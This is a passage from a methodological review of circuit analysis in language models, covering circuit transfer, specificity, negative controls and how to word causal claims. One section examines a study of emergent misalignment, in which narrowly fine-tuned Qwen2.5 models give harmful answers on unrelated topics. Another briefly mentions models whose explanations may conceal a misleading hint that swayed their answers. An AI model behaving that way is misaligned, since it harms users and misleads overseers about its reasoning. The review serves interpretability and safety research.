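| Disable the distinctive connections in the full model | The damage is similar on both templates | The damage falls mostly on its own template |
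| Swap an intermediate signal, such as which name repeats | Later components use it as before | Later components ignore it or go wrong |

The swap has to happen before the model has worked out the answer, for the reason given above. The transfer test also has to account for poor circuits. If template A's circuit recovers only 40% of the behaviour on template B, and B's own circuit recovers only 45%, the low transfer score is stronger evidence of a poor circuit search than of a difference in how the model handles the two templates. Testing larger circuits can help.

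The checks must also be able to detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues' tests did so on small transformers they had trained to follow two rules. In six of these models, directly disabling components had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, which makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing.

By these standards, Wu, Tonin and Cevher have good evidence on structure but only one example on function. Franco and colleagues go further and show that the signals differ but, as Makou and colleagues point out, did not test whether a circuit from one type of prompt works on another. The clearest functional evidence of different mechanisms comes from IOI and entity binding, where transfer failed in both directions. The evidence for equivalent circuits comes mostly from copying. Circuits for the similar task of completing a repeated sequence also transferred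 in every comparison by Rai, Geva and Yao. How far a circuit generalizes therefore probably depends on the task, so researchers should not take success on one task as reassurance about another.

### Consistency and specificity across tasks

A circuit that works on several tasks might implement a shared algorithm, or it might contain components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani distinguished two relevant properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across prompts for one task, and specific if disabling it harms that task more than disabling other tasks' circuits would.

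One study examined six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. To measure specificity, the researchers compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they disabled that task's own circuit and when they disabled each other task's circuit. The specificity gap is the loss from disabling the task's own circuit minus the average loss from disabling the others. If disabling the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and disabling each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap is 10 points.

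| Units and search method | Median reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Much of this pattern comes from the MLP layers, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

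These results weaken the argument, made in earlier studies, that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also belonged to its circuit for naming the colour of an object. Such an overlap can mean that two tasks share an algorithm, but circuits for addition and science questions overlap too. Researchers therefore need to show that circuits for related tasks overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones.

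A small specificity gap can also occur when circuits have task-specific parts. If disabling any of the six circuits brought accuracy on every task down to zero, the gap would be zero despite those parts. Li and Subramani partly address this by disabling the components found in only one circuit of a pair. For addition, these components were quite specific, and disabling them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, disabling such components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

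Some neuron circuits were exceptions too. Disabling the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so it was neither consistent nor necessary. Features from sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem either, since in Gemma-2-2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Researchers therefore have to choose a unit, such as heads or neurons, that suits the claim. A head that recurs in the circuits for nearly every prompt can support a claim about how the model does a task, unless it matters equally for everything else. A neuron circuit may show what distinguishes one task from another, but a list of neurons found on one prompt will mostly be wrong for the next.

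### Negative controls

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes checking the specificity of a circuit with a fixed set of tests, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for software. The proposal has four parts, which can be illustrated with IOI:

- The effect should survive irrelevant changes to the prompt. A circuit for IOI should still work if the store becomes a park and the drink becomes a book.
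- It should disappear on matched negatives, which look similar but lack the property under study. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", no name repeats, so a component that signals repeated names should have little effect.
- Intervening on the circuit should do little damage elsewhere, for example to the model's predictions on ordinary text.
- The circuit should do better than a cheap alternative of the same size, such as the heads that attend most to names.

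An intervention can look specific at one strength and destructive at another. The proposal therefore includes a "specificity frontier", a plot of the effect on the target behaviour against the damage elsewhere as the strength increases. Suppose two interventions both lower the logit difference on IOI by 2, but one reduces accuracy on other tasks by 1% and the other by 15%. They would look equally good in a study that reported only the effect on IOI. The evidence for the protocol so far comes from a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In these, testing the target behaviour alone did not reveal failures involving particular words and negation.

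The choice of baseline can make a control too easy to pass. Feldhus and colleagues looked for a shared "Latent Evaluator" by taking the connections common to two circuits, one for ratings from 1 to 5 and one for labels such as yes or no. They zeroed its components and checked whether the model still answered factual questions correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, while zeroing random sets of components of the same size lowered it to about 20%. They conclude that the evaluator is largely separate from factual knowledge in four of the five models, because zeroing it did no more damage than zeroing random sets.

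But guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so the random sets had destroyed the model's ability to answer, and hardly any intervention could do worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the evaluator lowered accuracy on a true-or-false test from 78.5% to 47.5%, also about chance, and this still counted as a pass because the random sets gave 48.7%. A fairer baseline would use components of similar general importance, and reporting the raw loss of accuracy beside the comparison would help.

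### Three misaligned models

Comparing a circuit across models requires deciding which heads correspond. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has no natural counterpart in Pythia, because separately trained models can implement the same function in different layers and heads. Researchers have to match heads by what they attend to and how they affect the output. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are easier to compare, since most of their structure comes from the original. The result can also depend on whether researchers compare heads or connections. When Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary transformer with a version trained to be sparse, the sets of top heads could look similar, but the overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

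*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) studies three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations of extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Misalignment shows in whole answers, so no single token is the right one to measure. Haseeb and Tahir averaged the activations separately for misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts, and used the difference between the averages as a direction in the residual stream at layer 23. They copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each copy moved the stream in that direction. Three of the 368 candidate heads (18.3, 21.1 and 21.4) ranked in the top five for all three models.

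Three random selections of five heads from 368 would have on average 5³/368², or less than 0.001, heads in common, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap. It is plausible that the three shared heads are important in general, since all of them are in the layers shortly before layer 23 and might respond to almost any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on harmless medical advice, which could have tested this, but they do not report which heads ranked highest in it.

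They next let the models write answers while replacing each model's own top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge rated misaligned but coherent.

| Model | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

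In each model, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets from the same layers, without making the answers less coherent. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter in each model. But the models share only three of their five selected heads, and the experiment did not test those three separately.

Haseeb and Tahir copied head activations from one fine-tuned model into another (the target) and measured how strongly the target preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. They normalized the result so that 0 matches the original model's heads and 1 matches the target's own. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were at least partly interchangeable.

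The highest value, from the sports model into the medical one, is a mean of ratios. The mean preferences were −0.066 with the original heads, −0.009 with the medical model's own heads and −0.011 with the sports model's heads. The ratio of means is 0.055/0.057, or about 0.96, so the apparent overshoot comes from how the ratios were averaged. Activations from the model trained on harmless advice would have been a useful control here too. If they had restored much of the preference, the shared heads would be carrying something common to fine-tuning in general.

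The response pairs also limit the comparison, because the medical model wrote all of them and Haseeb and Tahir used them to find the direction in all three models. Their shared style and subjects could make the selected heads more alike. However, replacing the medical model's heads had the smallest effect on the answers it wrote, so the bias did not simply favour that model.

The final tests used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each, or 144 answers per condition. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so Haseeb and Tahir resampled whole prompts. For the medical model, the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads was 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Resampling can't correct for how they chose the prompts. Without any intervention, the models gave misaligned answers to these nine prompts 39% to 51% of the time, compared with 27% to 35% on a broader set of 168. The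 benchmark included only prompts with a suitable misaligned answer from the medical model, which probably favoured prompts that elicit misalignment easily. The heads may matter less on prompts where misalignment is rarer.

The study therefore supports a claim about three fine-tuned versions of one model, each trained once. Testing the claim more broadly would require other base models, repeated training runs, response pairs from each model, and a new set of prompts.

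### Wording a claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about circuits should state the assumptions behind them. They describe a common mistake as treating a validation score as proof of a mechanism. A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour under certain interventions, but a different circuit might do so too. Their proposal has five requirements:

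1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test at least one of them, or say what finding would count against each.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if they failed.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the circuit includes all the relevant pathways, patching does not activate normally dormant pathways, and the output measure captures the behaviour. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit cast doubt on the second assumption.

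Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found no section on such assumptions in any of them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but that check used only titles, abstracts and other basic information, so it could not have found a section in the main text. The two people who coded the papers also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. The smaller check is better evidence of a gap, though Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not present the result as an estimate for the whole field.

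Their list omits the most important assumption for generality: that the tested prompts represent the target population. A study of IOI could state this as "the effect is about the same in templates we did not test" and check it by holding out two or three templates.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, adds that researchers interpreting a positive result should subtract the effect of a control that resembles the intervention as closely as possible but lacks the specific information the claim is about. The paper studied whether models' explanations of their answers use a misleading hint that had influenced those answers. In one model, changing activations along a direction that represented the hint had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect,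 so at most 39% could be due to the hint itself.

For a claim that two templates share a signal, the equivalent control would be to patch in an activation from a prompt that has the same template but a different signal. If the control changes the output as much as the original activation does, the effect does not depend on the signal.

Eftekharizadeh thinks a failed control supports only the conclusion "not established". The same caution applies when a circuit fails on a new template. The failure shows that this set of connections doesn't carry over, but the model might still use the same mechanism through connections the search left out.

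A carefully worded claim might read: "In GPT-2 small, this circuit recovers 85% of the average clean-corrupted gap on new prompts from the six templates used to find it, and 60% on three others. We measured logit difference, inserted activations from prompts with unrelated names, and kept only pairs the model answered correctly. We did not test other models." The numbers are invented, but a reader can use each part of the claim to decide what to vary next. If the circuit recovered only 10% on a tenth template, the claim about the other nine would still be true, and the researchers would know they had not found the mechanism for the whole task.
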